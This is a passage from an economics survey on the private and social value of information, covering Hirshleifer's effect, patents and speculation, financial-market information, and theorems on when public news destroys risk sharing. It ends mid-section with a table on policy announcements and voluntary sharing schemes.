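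One person would give up as much as 29% of their wealth to be the only one who knows, or 49% if they could also speculate. The community as a whole would pay nothing for the same news. The informed person's extra corn comes from the people who bought the worthless claims, and if there are a thousand of them, each loses too little to notice. But if everyone paid 29% of their wealth to find out, the news would be public and they would all be poorer. Hirshleifer compares this waste to mining gold for use as money, because prices rise to match the larger stock and it is no more useful than the smaller one.

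The informed person could also sell the secret, and their profit would then not depend on their own wealth. But anyone can claim to know the future, so the seller must convince buyers that the secret is real.

### When the news can guide production

Hirshleifer next lets each person invest one unit of current corn, which yields 2½ units next year, but only in a state the person must choose in advance. At the original prices, 2½ claims are worth 0.75 for state a and 1.25 for state b. Everyone therefore invests for state b, where corn is scarcer, even though state a is more likely. In an earlier working paper, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1967) calculates that the investment lowers the price of a claim to 0.297 for state a and 0.480 for state b, too little to change this choice. Both prices fall because current corn becomes scarcer, and the price for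 state b falls further because corn in that state becomes more plentiful.

Private information can make its owner richer without improving what they produce. Someone who privately knows that state a will occur will still invest for state b, even though that investment is wasted, because they can sell the resulting claims and buy more than four claims to state a with the proceeds. Investing directly for state a would give them only 2½.

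Public news does improve production. When everyone learns that state a will occur, claims to state b become worthless and everyone invests for state a. Each person then has 202.5 units next year instead of 200. With Hirshleifer's quantities, expected utility is 9.5392 without news, 9.5467 with public news and 10.2124 for someone who is the only person informed, so the gain from private news is about ninety times the gain from public news.

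Hirshleifer concludes that the incentive to gather private information is still excessive. But he compares one person's gain from private information with that same person's gain from public news, which benefits everybody. Public news is worth about 0.7 units of current corn to each person, or over 700 to a community of a thousand. One person would pay only about 57 for the private information, or 97 with speculation. Whether the spending is wasteful therefore depends on its cost and on whether the news becomes public in time.

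Speculators have a reason to release their information, because they profit when prices move. If they publish it before others have invested, they also improve production. In the working paper, Hirshleifer thought that people would tend to produce too much information but spread too little of it. He ends the abstract by recommending that the government support industrial research less "but industrial espionage more!"

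### Foreknowledge and discovery

The corn example is about what Hirshleifer calls foreknowledge, knowing early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that will stay hidden unless someone looks for it, such as a physical law or the millionth digit of π.

Hirshleifer argues that discovery creates the same opportunity for private profit. Suppose cheap thermonuclear power would be possible if someone could make an alloy with a very high melting point. Investors care whether anyone will make the alloy within a certain time, which is less likely than the alloy being possible at all. A researcher who succeeds can buy assets that cheap power will make more valuable and then announce the result. As with the corn, the profit from these purchases may exceed the research's value to society.

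A discovery can still have much larger social value than foreknowledge, because it can give people a technique they might otherwise never have had. Foreknowledge at best lets them act sooner on something they would have learned anyway.

Disagreement can make people pay for research even if nobody has a secret. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race, treated as research into which horse is fastest. Suppose the race costs $100 to run and the knowledge is worth $5 to society because it helps breeders. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90 from bets, which is too little to pay for the race alone. But two such owners can split the cost, and each then expects to come out $40 ahead. At least one of them is wrong. The bets only move money between people, so society loses $95.

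### Inventions and patents

Most economists had worried about the opposite problem. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a free-enterprise economy invests too little in research. Research is risky, and inventors cannot fully insure against failure, since full insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. They also have trouble charging for what they find. Buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Anyone who buys it can also copy it at little cost.

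Even an inventor with a secure patent may have too little incentive to invent. Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at price p, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 50 to 40. If the industry is competitive, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most 10 a unit, because firms would return to the old method if the royalty were higher. The price stays at 50, the industry sells 50 units, and the inventor earns 500. If everyone could use the invention free, the price would fall to 40 and the total benefit would be 550. An invention that costs 520 would therefore be worth making, but no inventor would pay for it. A monopolist would have even less reason to, since its profit would rise by only 275, from 625 to 900.

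Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. Charging for the results also discourages people from using them, although letting one more person use them costs almost nothing. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not seek profit, should finance research.

Hirshleifer replied that inventors can also profit by betting on the price changes their inventions will cause. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly in vain, to make people pay for using it. But he was also the first to know that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, which would affect the price of cotton, the value of land and of enslaved people, and the prospects of warehouses and shippers. He could have bet on these changes, though apparently he did not.

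An invention's technological effects are improvements in what people can produce, and its pecuniary effects are the shifts in wealth that occur when prices change. If a patent gave the inventor the whole technological benefit, private and social incentives would match, and an inventor who could also profit from the pecuniary effects would be overpaid. In the example above, suppose the new method uses less copper and the inventor can make 100 by betting on a fall in the copper price. The invention now brings in 600, so the inventor would pay 590 to develop it, even though society would gain at most 550.

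Such bets have limits because inventors may have little money to stake and cannot insure against the many other events that affect prices. Whitney, for example, could not have been sure that cotton would get cheaper. The size of the price changes also has no fixed relation to the value of the invention. Hirshleifer notes that a small improvement in locomotives might lead planners to choose a different railway route, with large effects on land prices. He ends in an "agnostic position" because speculative profits weaken the case for patents but may be too small to replace them.

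For research and development overall, the evidence favours Arrow. *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026) reviews studies in which social returns greatly exceed private ones, mainly because other people benefit from the results. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) finds very large social returns even after allowing for the business that innovators take from rivals. These are averages over many kinds of research, so some projects may still attract too much money.

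### Too much information in asset markets?

Hirshleifer's argument seems to fit financial trading better, because much of the information there is foreknowledge. An extreme case is the race between high-speed traders to act on a price change before slower traders can withdraw their old offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) finds about one such race a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Adjusting a price that much sooner seems unlikely to improve anyone's investment decisions, yet the paper estimates that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

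Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information: A Puzzle*, estimate what all private information about US shares is worth to the traders who hold it. They assume that the dealers who set prices break even on average, so informed traders gain what uninformed ones lose. An uninformed trader loses when buying pushes the price up or selling pushes it down. Because informed traders spread their orders out to hide them, Kadan and Manela can estimate these losses from prices and total orders without knowing who was informed.

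The result is 0.04% of the value of the stock market a year. From 2003 to 2024, investors spent about 0.50% a year searching for better returns, over ten times as much. Some of that money pays for other services, but the gap suggests that many investors spend more on information than it is worth even to them. The estimate does not measure the information's value to society, since informed trading can also make prices a better guide for firms deciding where to invest.

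Kurlat tries to measure the social share of the gain for banks that judge the quality of assets. A bank with more expertise avoids more bad assets, which is partly a gain at other banks' expense. But expertise can also raise the price of good assets, and owners who would have kept them then sell to someone who can make better use of them. Kurlat (2016), in the working-paper version of *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, derives the ratio of the social to the private value of a little more expertise:

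r = η(1 − (1 − f)/α)

Here f is the share of bad assets among those that banks buy, α is the average value that banks receive per dollar spent, and η measures how strongly sales of good assets respond to an inflow of capital. If 20% of the assets are bad and banks receive $1.10 of value per dollar spent, a good asset worth $1 to a bank sells for about 73 cents (0.8/1.1), so persuading one more reluctant owner to sell creates about 27 cents of value. If η is 0.5, r is about 0.14.

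The 2016 version puts r between 0.64 and 0.83 for venture capital. The published version, Kurlat (2019), puts it at 0.16 for underwriting junk bonds (bonds with a high risk of default). On that estimate, underwriters who earn one more dollar through expertise add only 16 cents to total output and take the other 84 from someone else. The figures depend on Kurlat's model of what financial firms do, but they suggest that the waste varies a lot between markets.

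### Taxes and subsidies on information

Traders may also gather too little information, as Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) show in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*. In their model, each trader pays for a private signal about an asset's value and then submits a schedule of how much to buy at each price. Welfare depends on who ends up with the asset and on the costs of trading and supplying it. Payments from buyers to sellers cancel out, as the informed person's gain does in the corn example.

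Traders who act on their signals make the price more informative, which helps others judge the asset. They receive nothing for this help, so they react too little to their signals. But signals also contain errors, and when traders act on these errors, they move the price and lead other people to hold the wrong amount of the asset. Traders ignore this harm too, so they react too much.

Pavan and colleagues find that the slope of the schedules shows which effect is stronger. If traders buy less as the price rises, they react too strongly to their signals. If they buy more, because a high price is such good news about the asset, they react too weakly. For example, suppose the asset's value and the error in each trader's signal both have variance 1, the errors are independent, and the model's trading-cost and supply-slope parameters are both 1. Traders then react too strongly if the variance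 of random supply shocks is above 1/9. Below 1/9, they react too weakly, because the price is informative enough that traders help each other more than they harm each other.

A government could correct the trading with a tax whose marginal rate rises with the size of a trade when traders react too strongly to their information, and falls as trades get larger when they react too weakly. But if traders' signals share some errors, perhaps because they read the same reports, this tax would not also correct how much information they buy. A government that can observe spending on information should then also tax that spending when traders react too strongly and subsidise it when they react too weakly. If it cannot observe the spending, it can make the tax on each trade depend on the total volume of trading. Better information then helps traders predict their tax rate as well as the asset's value,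 so the government can use the tax to adjust how much information they want to buy.

A simple percentage tax on transactions, which many people have proposed to discourage speculation, only does harm in this model. Traders were already responding correctly to the price, given how they used their signals, and the tax distorts that response. It doesn't change how strongly they react to their signals or how much they are willing to pay for them, so the best rate is zero.

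Davila (2023), in *Optimal Financial Transaction Taxes*, reaches the opposite conclusion for investors who trade because they disagree, like the owners in Hirshleifer's horse race. If their disagreements are unrelated to their other reasons for trading, and the government judges welfare by any single set of beliefs, the best tax is positive. The government could find the right rate by adjusting the tax until people trade only as much as they would without the disagreement.

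## Who loses from early information when markets are complete?

Early news can hurt everyone even when markets are complete, but it does not always do so. The two farmers both lost from hearing a forecast before they could trade, although they could still buy a claim for every state. Green analyzes the possible cases for pure exchange, assuming that everyone has the same beliefs and hears the same news. The effect depends on whether people trade before or after the news, and on whether they consume anything when it arrives.

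### Trading before the news

If people trade before the news arrives and consume only once they know the state, the news changes nothing. This was the case when the two farmers agreed, before the forecast, to share the harvest. Making their contract also depend on the forecast would only have added risk. Hatchondo notes that Marshall reached the same conclusion in 1974.

News can be useful if people also consume when it arrives, because they can adjust how much they consume. Suppose a storekeeper has 100 sacks of grain now, and a grower will harvest 400 sacks next year if it is wet and none if it is dry. Wet and dry are equally likely. The storekeeper cares only about the average number of sacks they eat over the two years. The grower keeps animals, and each needs one sack now and another next year to survive.

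Without a forecast, the grower buys all the stored grain by promising 300 sacks of the harvest if the year is wet. In a wet year, 100 animals survive. In a dry year, they all starve, and the stored grain they ate is wasted. The storekeeper eats 300 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry year, an average of 150.

Now suppose everyone knows that a perfect forecast will arrive before anyone uses the stored grain. The grower needs the grain only if the forecast is "wet", and pays the same 300 sacks for it only in that case. The storekeeper keeps the 100 sacks if the forecast is "dry", and so eats 200 on average. The grower does as well as before.

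Green shows that better news cannot hurt everyone when people trade first in this way. Complete markets lead to a plan that cannot be changed to make everyone better off, given what people know when they consume. Better news adds possible plans and removes none, since people can always agree to ignore it.

Some people can still lose, because prices change. Suppose a traveller who eats only this year owns 12 sacks of the wet-year harvest, too few to affect prices, and has logarithmic utility. Without a forecast, each stored sack costs 3 harvest sacks, so the traveller gets 4 for certain. If a forecast is coming, a stored sack delivered only after a "wet" forecast costs 3 harvest sacks and one delivered only after a "dry" forecast costs 1, so a certain sack costs 4. The traveller does best to spend half on each, and eats 2 sacks after a "wet" forecast or 6 after a "dry" one. That gamble is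 worth only about as much to the traveller as 3.5 sacks for certain, compared with 4 without the forecast.

The forecast was useful because the grower valued a sack now more if another would follow. If people's enjoyment of this year's grain did not depend on next year's, they would have no reason to divide the stored grain differently after the news. This property of preferences is called time-additivity, and Hakansson, Kunkel and Ohlson (1982) list it in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for Information to have Social Value in Pure Exchange* among the things that the social value of public information depends on.

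### Trading only after the news

The Hirshleifer effect appears when people cannot trade until the news is out, but even then someone may gain. Suppose a farmer with logarithmic utility owns 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and none in a dry year, again with equal odds. A risk-neutral merchant, who cares only about average consumption, owns 50 sacks in a dry year and none in a wet one. The merchant cannot promise grain they don't have.

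Without a forecast, each claim's price equals its average payout. The farmer swaps 50 wet claims for 50 dry ones and is guaranteed 50 sacks. The table shows what happens if the traders hear a forecast that is right 60% of the time before trading.

| Forecast | Farmer, wet year | Farmer, dry year | Merchant, wet year | Merchant, dry year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| "Wet" | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
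| "Dry" | 40 | 40 | 60 | 10 |

After a "wet" forecast, the farmer's claims are worth more, and at fair prices the farmer would buy a guaranteed 60 sacks. But only 50 sacks exist in a dry year, so the price of dry claims rises above what they pay on average. The merchant trades claims that pay 20 sacks on average for claims that pay 24. After a "dry" forecast, there is enough grain to insure the farmer fully, so the price is fair and the merchant makes no profit.

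Before the forecast, the merchant therefore expects 27 sacks, compared with 25 if there were no forecast. The farmer's certainty equivalent falls from 50 sacks to 47.2.

### Why someone must lose

Green proves that such a gain always comes at someone's expense. If markets are complete and people trade only after the news, at least one person's expected utility would be at least as high without it. If everyone is also strictly risk averse and the news changes what someone consumes, at least one person would be strictly better off without it. Green takes the condition about consumption for granted. Green credits Hirshleifer with the idea, but knew of no earlier statement of the general result.

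To prove it, write x(s, k) for what a person consumes in state k after signal s. Now average over the signals, weighting each by its probability in that state:

x̄(k) = Σₛ P(s | k) x(s, k)

Averaging over the forecasts in each state gives each person a plan that depends on the state but not on the news. In the example, the forecast is "wet" in 60% of wet years, so the farmer's average in a wet year is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 sacks. The farmer's average in a dry year is 44 sacks. The merchant averages 48 sacks in a wet year and 6 in a dry year.

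These averages are feasible. The farmer and merchant together consume the whole harvest after either forecast, so their averages also add up to the harvest, which is 100 sacks in a wet year and 50 in a dry one.

A risk-averse person likes the averaged plan at least as much as the original because it removes the variation caused by the news. The farmer's certainty equivalent rises from 47.2 to 47.8, and the merchant still expects 27.

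By a standard theorem of economics, when markets are complete and people trade without news, no feasible plan that depends only on the state can make everyone better off than the market does. The averaged plan is one such plan, so at least one person is at least as well off trading without news as under the averaged plan. That plan was at least as good for them as trading with news, so they do at least as well without news as with it. Here that person is the farmer, who would have 50 sacks for certain without news.

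Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, write that a public signal "cannot improve welfare" when markets are complete and people start out uninformed. This is true in the sense that the signal cannot make everyone better off. The theorem still allows everyone but one person to gain, and the merchant would still favor the forecast.

### Why more news need not do more harm

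Green's theorem compares news with no news, so it does not imply that more news is worse than less. If people have already heard one signal, the theorem applies again to any further news, and someone would do better without it. But who that is may depend on the first signal's value, so further news may leave nobody worse off when expected welfare is calculated before the first signal arrives.

Suppose that one of six farmers, each equally likely to be chosen, will get a good field, which yields 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one. The other five will get poor fields, which each yield 10 sacks in a dry year and none in a wet one. A farmer who consumes c sacks has utility c if c is at most 20, and 20 + 20 log(c/20) if c is above 20, so extra sacks are worth less to a rich farmer than to a poor one.

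If the farmers trade before they know who has the good field, they can share whatever grows, and each has an expected utility of 12.5. If they find out first, the farmer with the good field is in the same position as the farmer who traded with the merchant, and the other five together are in the merchant's position, so they make the same trades as that farmer and the merchant did.

| News before trade | Utility with the good field | Utility with a poor field | Expected utility before any news |
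|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.50 |
| Who has the good field | 38.3 | 5.0 | 10.55 |
| The same, and a forecast that is right 60% of the time | 37.2 | 5.4 | 10.70 |
| The same, and a perfect forecast | 26.1 | 5.0 | 8.52 |

The news becomes more informative with each row, but expected utility falls, rises and then falls again. Hearing who has the good field makes one farmer rich and the rest poor. The weak forecast then lowers the rich farmer's utility by 1.1 units and raises each poor farmer's by 0.4. Since every farmer is five times as likely to be poor as rich, they would all choose to have the forecast if they had to hear who has the good field anyway. A perfect forecast does the most harm because it leaves them with nothing to trade.

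The weak forecast helps only through its effect on prices. The farmers could do even better by ignoring it and agreeing to the averaged plan, under which the rich farmer gets 52 or 44 sacks and the others share the rest. That would raise each farmer's expected utility to 10.74.

Gottardi and Rahi report that Campbell proved a general result of this kind in 2004. If a plan is feasible with better public information and everyone is still willing to accept it after the news, then with worse information there is always another plan that meets the same two conditions and, judged beforehand, is better for some people and worse for nobody. More news can therefore improve market outcomes, but it cannot improve the best plan that people could arrange among themselves.

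### When everyone loses

In some economies, better information before trade makes everyone worse off. Schlee proves this for economies with a representative agent, where the total demand for claims is the same as if one person owned all the wealth. Hatchondo lists two more cases from Schlee's paper. In the first, there is no aggregate risk, so the total harvest is the same in every state, as it was for the two farmers with fields on the hill and in the valley. In the second, some traders are risk-neutral. All three results apply to people who have the same beliefs and hear the same signal.

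In all three cases, news that makes a state more likely raises the price of claims on that state in proportion to its probability. Let m(k) denote the price of a claim on state k divided by that state's probability. If there is no aggregate risk, or if risk-neutral traders set the prices, m is the same for every state. With an imaginary representative agent, m(k) is the agent's marginal utility when consuming the whole harvest in state k, and news does not change it.

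Now apply the averaging argument to one person at a time. Someone who starts with e(k) sacks in state k can afford the plan x(s, k) after signal s if

Σₖ P(k | s) m(k) [x(s, k) − e(k)] = 0

Multiplying by the probability of each signal and adding up gives

Σₖ P(k) m(k) [x̄(k) − e(k)] = 0

which means that the person could have afforded their averaged plan without any news. If they are risk averse, they like it at least as much, so they cannot gain from the news. The same steps work for comparing a more informative signal with a less informative one, so in these economies more news is never better for anyone.

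The merchant's gain depended on m changing with the news. At the prices without a forecast, the merchant's 50 dry claims are worth 50 sacks, while the averaged plan of 48 and 6 costs 54. The plan is feasible for the farmer and the merchant together, but the merchant could not afford it. Although risk-neutral, the merchant runs out of grain after a "wet" forecast and can no longer keep the price fair. Risk-neutral traders therefore need enough wealth to meet the demand for insurance before their presence guarantees that nobody gains. They don't lose from the news, since their average consumption stays the same.

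An economy in which everyone has logarithmic utility has a representative agent, even if the total harvest varies. Suppose the harvest is 200 sacks in a wet year and 100 in a dry one, with equal odds. One person owns three quarters of the wet harvest and a quarter of the dry one, and a second person owns the rest. Without news, they trade so that each gets half of whatever grows, which is worth as much to each as 70.7 sacks for certain. A perfect forecast before they trade leaves the first with 150 sacks in a wet year or 25 in a dry one, and the second with 50 or 75. Each of these gambles is worth only 61.2 sacks for certain.

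The representative agent, an imaginary person who owns the whole harvest, would consume 200 or 100 sacks with or without the forecast, and so would be indifferent to it. Schlee therefore calls this agent "normatively unrepresentative". Verrecchia (1982), in *The Use of Mathematical Models in Financial Accounting*, recounts a debate in accounting about how to choose disclosure rules when each rule benefits some investors and harms others. Cushing pointed out in 1977 that the problem vanishes if investors do not differ. Schlee's result implies that an economist who uses a representative investor to judge a disclosure rule could miss a loss to every real investor.

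### People who have already traded

Hakansson and colleagues conclude that the case for public information is "much stronger than previously suggested". Part of the reason is that people in their result, as Hatchondo explains, begin with what they would hold after trading without news. When the news arrives, anyone can keep those holdings, so nobody needs to end up worse off, and people trade only if they expect to gain.

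According to Hatchondo, people might trade after the news because they still differ in how much they would pay to move consumption from one state to another, or because they draw sufficiently different conclusions from the news. Neither reason applies in Green's setting, so the news has no effect there. Hatchondo adds that Hakansson and colleagues cannot rule out harm if people could not trade beforehand.

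Verrecchia reads a 1979 paper by Hakansson and others as saying that information has social value if people who have already traded trade again after hearing it. Verrecchia is wary of judging disclosure this way. Almost any announcement leads to some trading, so a regulator could use this definition to justify almost any disclosure rule.

Public information can help people who are wrong about the odds. Verrecchia imagines two potato farmers on opposite sides of a mountain range. Each summer it rains on only one side, and both sides are equally likely. The farmer who gets the rain grows 3,000 bushels, and the other grows none. Yet each farmer is 90% sure that the rain will fall on their own side. Verrecchia says that they will not trade until someone explains the weather to them. But with the utility function in the example, they would fear an empty harvest so much that they would insure almost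 completely even without that explanation.

The idea works better with logarithmic utility. Each farmer then arranges to have 2,700 bushels if it rains on their own side and 300 otherwise. When they learn the true odds, they trade again so that each is sure of 1,500. This raises each farmer's certainty equivalent from 900 to 1,500 if we calculate it with the true odds, but lowers it from about 2,170 to 1,500 if we use the odds each farmer first believed. Whether learning the true odds made them better off therefore depends on which beliefs we use to judge it, a problem Verrecchia raises for this whole literature.

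People can also disagree because they have seen different evidence. In Hatchondo's model, people trade shares in a tree whose dividend may be high or low. Some are rich and some are poor, and nobody knows how many of each there are. The rich can better bear the risk, so they should buy shares from the poor. But a poor person infers from their own bad luck that many others are poor too. They conclude that the price is low because others need to sell, and that the tree is probably a better investment than its price suggests. The rich infer the opposite, so the poor keep shares they should sell.

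More precise private signals bring these beliefs closer together, which encourages people to share risk, but they also strengthen the Hirshleifer effect. Hatchondo finds that welfare can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. If everyone received the same signals instead, the model would be one of the economies Schlee studied, and better information would make people worse off.

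## When does public information help despite the lost insurance?

Green's proof that someone always loses from early news assumes a fixed harvest, complete markets, contracts that everyone keeps, and traders who all start with the same information. If one of these assumptions fails, public news may do enough good to make up for the insurance it destroys.

### When news raises output

Suppose the two farmers, one on the hill and one in the valley, can plan better if they know what the season will bring. Without a forecast they grow 100 sacks between them and split the harvest equally. An early, perfect forecast lets them raise the total to T, but all of it still grows on one of the two fields. If they have no contract when the forecast arrives, each farmer gets T or nothing, with equal odds. With square-root utility this gamble is worth T/4 sacks for certain, so the forecast is better than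 the sure 50 sacks each gets without it only if T exceeds 200, twice the original harvest.

If the farmers agree to split the crop before the forecast, each gets T/2, and any T above 100 is a gain. With a crop of 150, each gets a certain 75 sacks, whereas without the earlier agreement each would face a gamble worth 37.5. But the contract also halves the reward for planning. If growing the extra 50 sacks takes work that the hill farmer would do only for at least 30 sacks, he won't do it for the 25 he keeps, unless the contract also compensates him for the work.

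A smaller gain in output is enough to make a less accurate forecast worthwhile. Suppose that planning raises the crop to T whether or not the forecast turns out right, and that the farmers trade only after hearing it. The forecast is then worthwhile if T is above 200/(1 + 2√(q(1 − q))), where q is its accuracy.

| Accuracy q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total crop needed | 101 | 104 | 111 | 125 | 200 |

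A forecast that is right nine times in ten may be good enough for most planning, so the farmers could do best with one that is less than certain.

The required gain also depends on how much people dislike risk. Economists often measure this by relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. At 0.25, a perfect forecast raises expected welfare if the crop exceeds 126 sacks, and at 0.75 the crop must exceed 800. With logarithmic utility no harvest is large enough, because one farmer is left with no grain.

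In Hirshleifer's corn example, public news improved production without reducing insurance, because everyone owned the same crop. *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2003) studies production when there is some insurance to lose. As Hatchondo describes the model, productivity depends on the sum of two random shocks, and people learn something about one of them before they trade. News about a risk that nobody can trade always has positive value, but news about a tradable risk can be harmful if people are risk averse enough. The critical level of relative risk aversion is below 0.5, which is low enough that even the two farmers exceed it.

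Opening a market for risk can therefore make useful news harmful, as it did for the exporter who could sell currency in advance. In *The Value of Information in Production Economies*, Eckwert and Zilcha (2001) find that better information is always beneficial in certain economies with risk-neutral producers and risk-averse consumers, if there are no markets for sharing risk. In *The Value of Information in Some General Equilibrium Models*, they show that introducing such markets may overturn a result of this kind. In the working-paper version of the 2003 article, they suggest as a rule of thumb that information tends to be worth less the more efficiently an economy already allocates its large risks. But they also show there that news can have negative value in a production economy even without risk-sharing markets.

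### Protecting oneself or trading the risk

Public information can also help people limit their own losses. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, compare this self-insurance with market insurance, in which people trade a risk before anyone knows how it will turn out. In their model, which has no formal insurance contracts, public information helps people react to shocks but also makes the shocks common knowledge, which restricts trade in the risk. They characterise when market insurance is superior, and in those cases public information is socially undesirable even if it is free and precise.

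A small example illustrates the comparison. A farmer's crop will be 100 sacks or nothing, with equal odds, and a risk-neutral merchant will buy it in the field for 50. If everyone learns early that the crop will fail, the merchant won't buy it, but the farmer can abandon the field and earn w sacks by working elsewhere. With early news the farmer therefore gets 100 or w, and without it a sure 50. The news is better if

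½u(100) + ½u(w) > u(50)

The news helps the farmer only if w is above 17.2 with square-root utility, or above 25 with logarithmic utility. When w is between 0 and the threshold, the news raises the farmer's average income but leaves the farmer worse off. If there were no merchant, the news would help at any w above zero.

Gaballo and Ordoñez find that even when people are kept uninformed, they provide too little market insurance because they ignore how their own trading benefits others in the wider economy.

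In an earlier paper with the same title, Ordoñez and Gaballo (2017) study investors who may suddenly need cash and have to sell an asset early. Information helps them invest well but lowers the asset's value as a source of quick cash. Both effects depend on how many people acquire information, so the same economy can have different equilibria, some with too much information and too little liquidity, and others with too little information and poor investment.

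### When some claims cannot be bought

If markets are incomplete, public information can be useful even in an economy without production. People can hold different portfolios depending on the news, so a few contracts can provide payoffs that would otherwise require many.

Suppose a grower's crop will sell at a price of 10, 20 or 30, with equal odds. The whole crop will be worth 40 at the low price, 70 at the middle price, and 40 at the high price, which comes with a poor harvest. The only available contract is a futures contract, which pays the difference between the final price and a price agreed now, and the agreed price always equals the expected final price. Without news, futures don't help this grower, because a contract that adds 10 in one of the two cases where the crop is worth 40 takes away 10 in the other.

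Now suppose everyone will learn halfway through the season whether the price will be 30. The grower can then remove all risk by trading both before and after this news. The grower starts by buying one contract at 20. If the price will be 30, the contract gains 10 and brings the grower's total to 50. Otherwise, the futures price falls to 15, so the grower loses 5 and then sells three contracts at 15. These gain 15 if the price ends at 10 and lose 15 if it ends at 20, so the total is again 50 in both cases.

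More detailed news would prevent this. If everyone learned the exact price halfway through, they would have nothing left to trade in the second round, and the grower would again end up with 40, 70 or 40.

Green proves that a producer with fixed output who can trade fairly priced futures both before and after the news is never worse off with some information than with none. The producer can always hold the same number of contracts in both rounds and ignore the news. But improving that information can still hurt, and Green gives an example in which it hurts every risk-averse producer. If the market opens only after the news, some information can be worse than none. Suppose the grower's crop were worth 40, 50 or 60 at a low, middle or high price. Selling one contract in advance would remove all the risk, but if the news came before the grower could sell, the grower would be exposed to that risk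 again.

Green also finds conditions under which better information always helps a producer who can trade in both rounds, but considers them extremely restrictive. They hold, for instance, when the price, the crop's value and the signal are jointly normal.

Options remove most of the problem. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price, so its payoff need not rise or fall steadily with the market price. Three options to buy at 20 and three to sell at 20 together pay the grower 30 if the price ends at 10 or 30, and nothing if it ends at 20. If the grower buys them at their fair cost of 20 before any news arrives, the grower ends up with 50 in every case.

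Green proves that if options trade at every possible strike price, both before and after the news, better information can only widen the range of profits and losses that a producer can arrange. The proof requires different readings of the signal to lead to different market prices, because otherwise the payoffs on the early options would not distinguish between the readings. With finitely many states and readings, this requirement fails only by coincidence. News can still be valuable in such a market because option payoffs depend on the price, not on the size of one producer's crop. But Green assumes fair prices and does not model the people on the other side of these trades, who may be unwilling to take on unlimited risk.

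Gottardi and Rahi account for both the gain from public information and the lost insurance. In their example, two people share a fixed total in each of four equally likely states, and two shocks shift income between them. With a total of 100, a large shock of 20 and a small one of 10, the first person's income is 40, 20, 60 and 80 in states 1 to 4, and the second person has the rest. They can trade two assets. One pays 2 in state 1 and −1 in state 3, and the other pays −1 in state 2 and 2 in state 4. Utility is quadratic, so each person cares only about the average and variance of their consumption, and the average is always 50.

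| First person consumes | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own income, no trade | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 500 |
| Trade without news | 64 | 32 | 48 | 56 | 140 |
| Trade after news of the large shock | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 400 |
| Trade after news of the small shock | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Without news, the two people can use the assets to insure most of the large shock but none of the small one. News that separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4 reveals the large shock, so they can no longer insure it. They can then insure the small shock completely, which cuts the variance by 100, but losing the insurance against the large shock raises it by 360. News that separates states 1 and 4 from states 2 and 3 reveals the small shock. They could not insure that shock anyway, so they lose nothing, and they can now insure the large one completely.

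Gottardi and Rahi call the gain from better use of the assets the Blackwell effect, and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect. An announcement helps here if it resolves a risk that got in the way of people's trades, and does harm if it resolves one they were already sharing.

A planner with the same two assets and the same news could do better than the market. After news of the large shock, the planner could combine the trades that people make with news and those they make without it. The first person would then consume 54, 42, 58 or 46, with a variance of only 40. Both people would prefer this to trading without news, even after hearing which shock has occurred. In states 1 and 2, the first person would get 54 or 42 instead of 64 or 32. That is an average of 48 sacks, but the first person can get only 30 by trading after the news. The market does not close this gap of about 18 sacks because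 the second person, having learned that the large shock is in their favour, has no reason to hand them over.

Milne and Shefrin published an earlier example in 1987 in which news lowers welfare when markets are incomplete. Gottardi and Rahi prove a more general result: in almost every economy that meets their conditions, some small change in public information makes everyone better off and another makes everyone worse off. For any chosen group, there is also a change that helps its members and hurts everyone else. The theorem requires the number of states to be at least twice the number of assets times the number of people, and the number of people to exceed the number of assets by at most one. It does not identify which news has which effect, so a regulator could not use it to judge a particular announcement. The limit on the number of people also makes it hard to apply to real markets,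 unless people fall into a few similar groups.

### Contracts that people can walk away from

Stoltenberg and Lepetyuk (2009), in *Policy announcements and welfare*, show that news about a risk that hits everyone equally can do harm if people are free to leave the arrangements by which they share their other risks. This holds even though people cannot insure one another against the common risk, so the news takes away no insurance against it.

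Their simplest model has two years. Each year, half of the people have a high income and half a low one, independently of the year before. In the second year, the government takes either everything or nothing, with equal probability. After seeing their first income, people decide whether to stay in a sharing scheme, and those who stay must honour it in the second year.

Suppose income is either 100 sacks or nothing, utility is the square root of consumption, and both years count equally. Someone who gets 100 sacks and leaves the scheme has a utility of 10 this year and an average of 5 next year if the government takes nothing. The scheme must offer at least as much to keep them. The best scheme lets them keep x sacks this year and guarantees them x next year unless the government takes the crop.

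| What people know about next year | Condition for staying | Lucky person keeps this year | Unlucky person receives this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5√x = 12.5 | 69.4 | 30.6 |
| The crop is safe | 2√x = 15 | 56.3 | 43.8 |
| The government will take it | √x = 10 | 100 | 0 |

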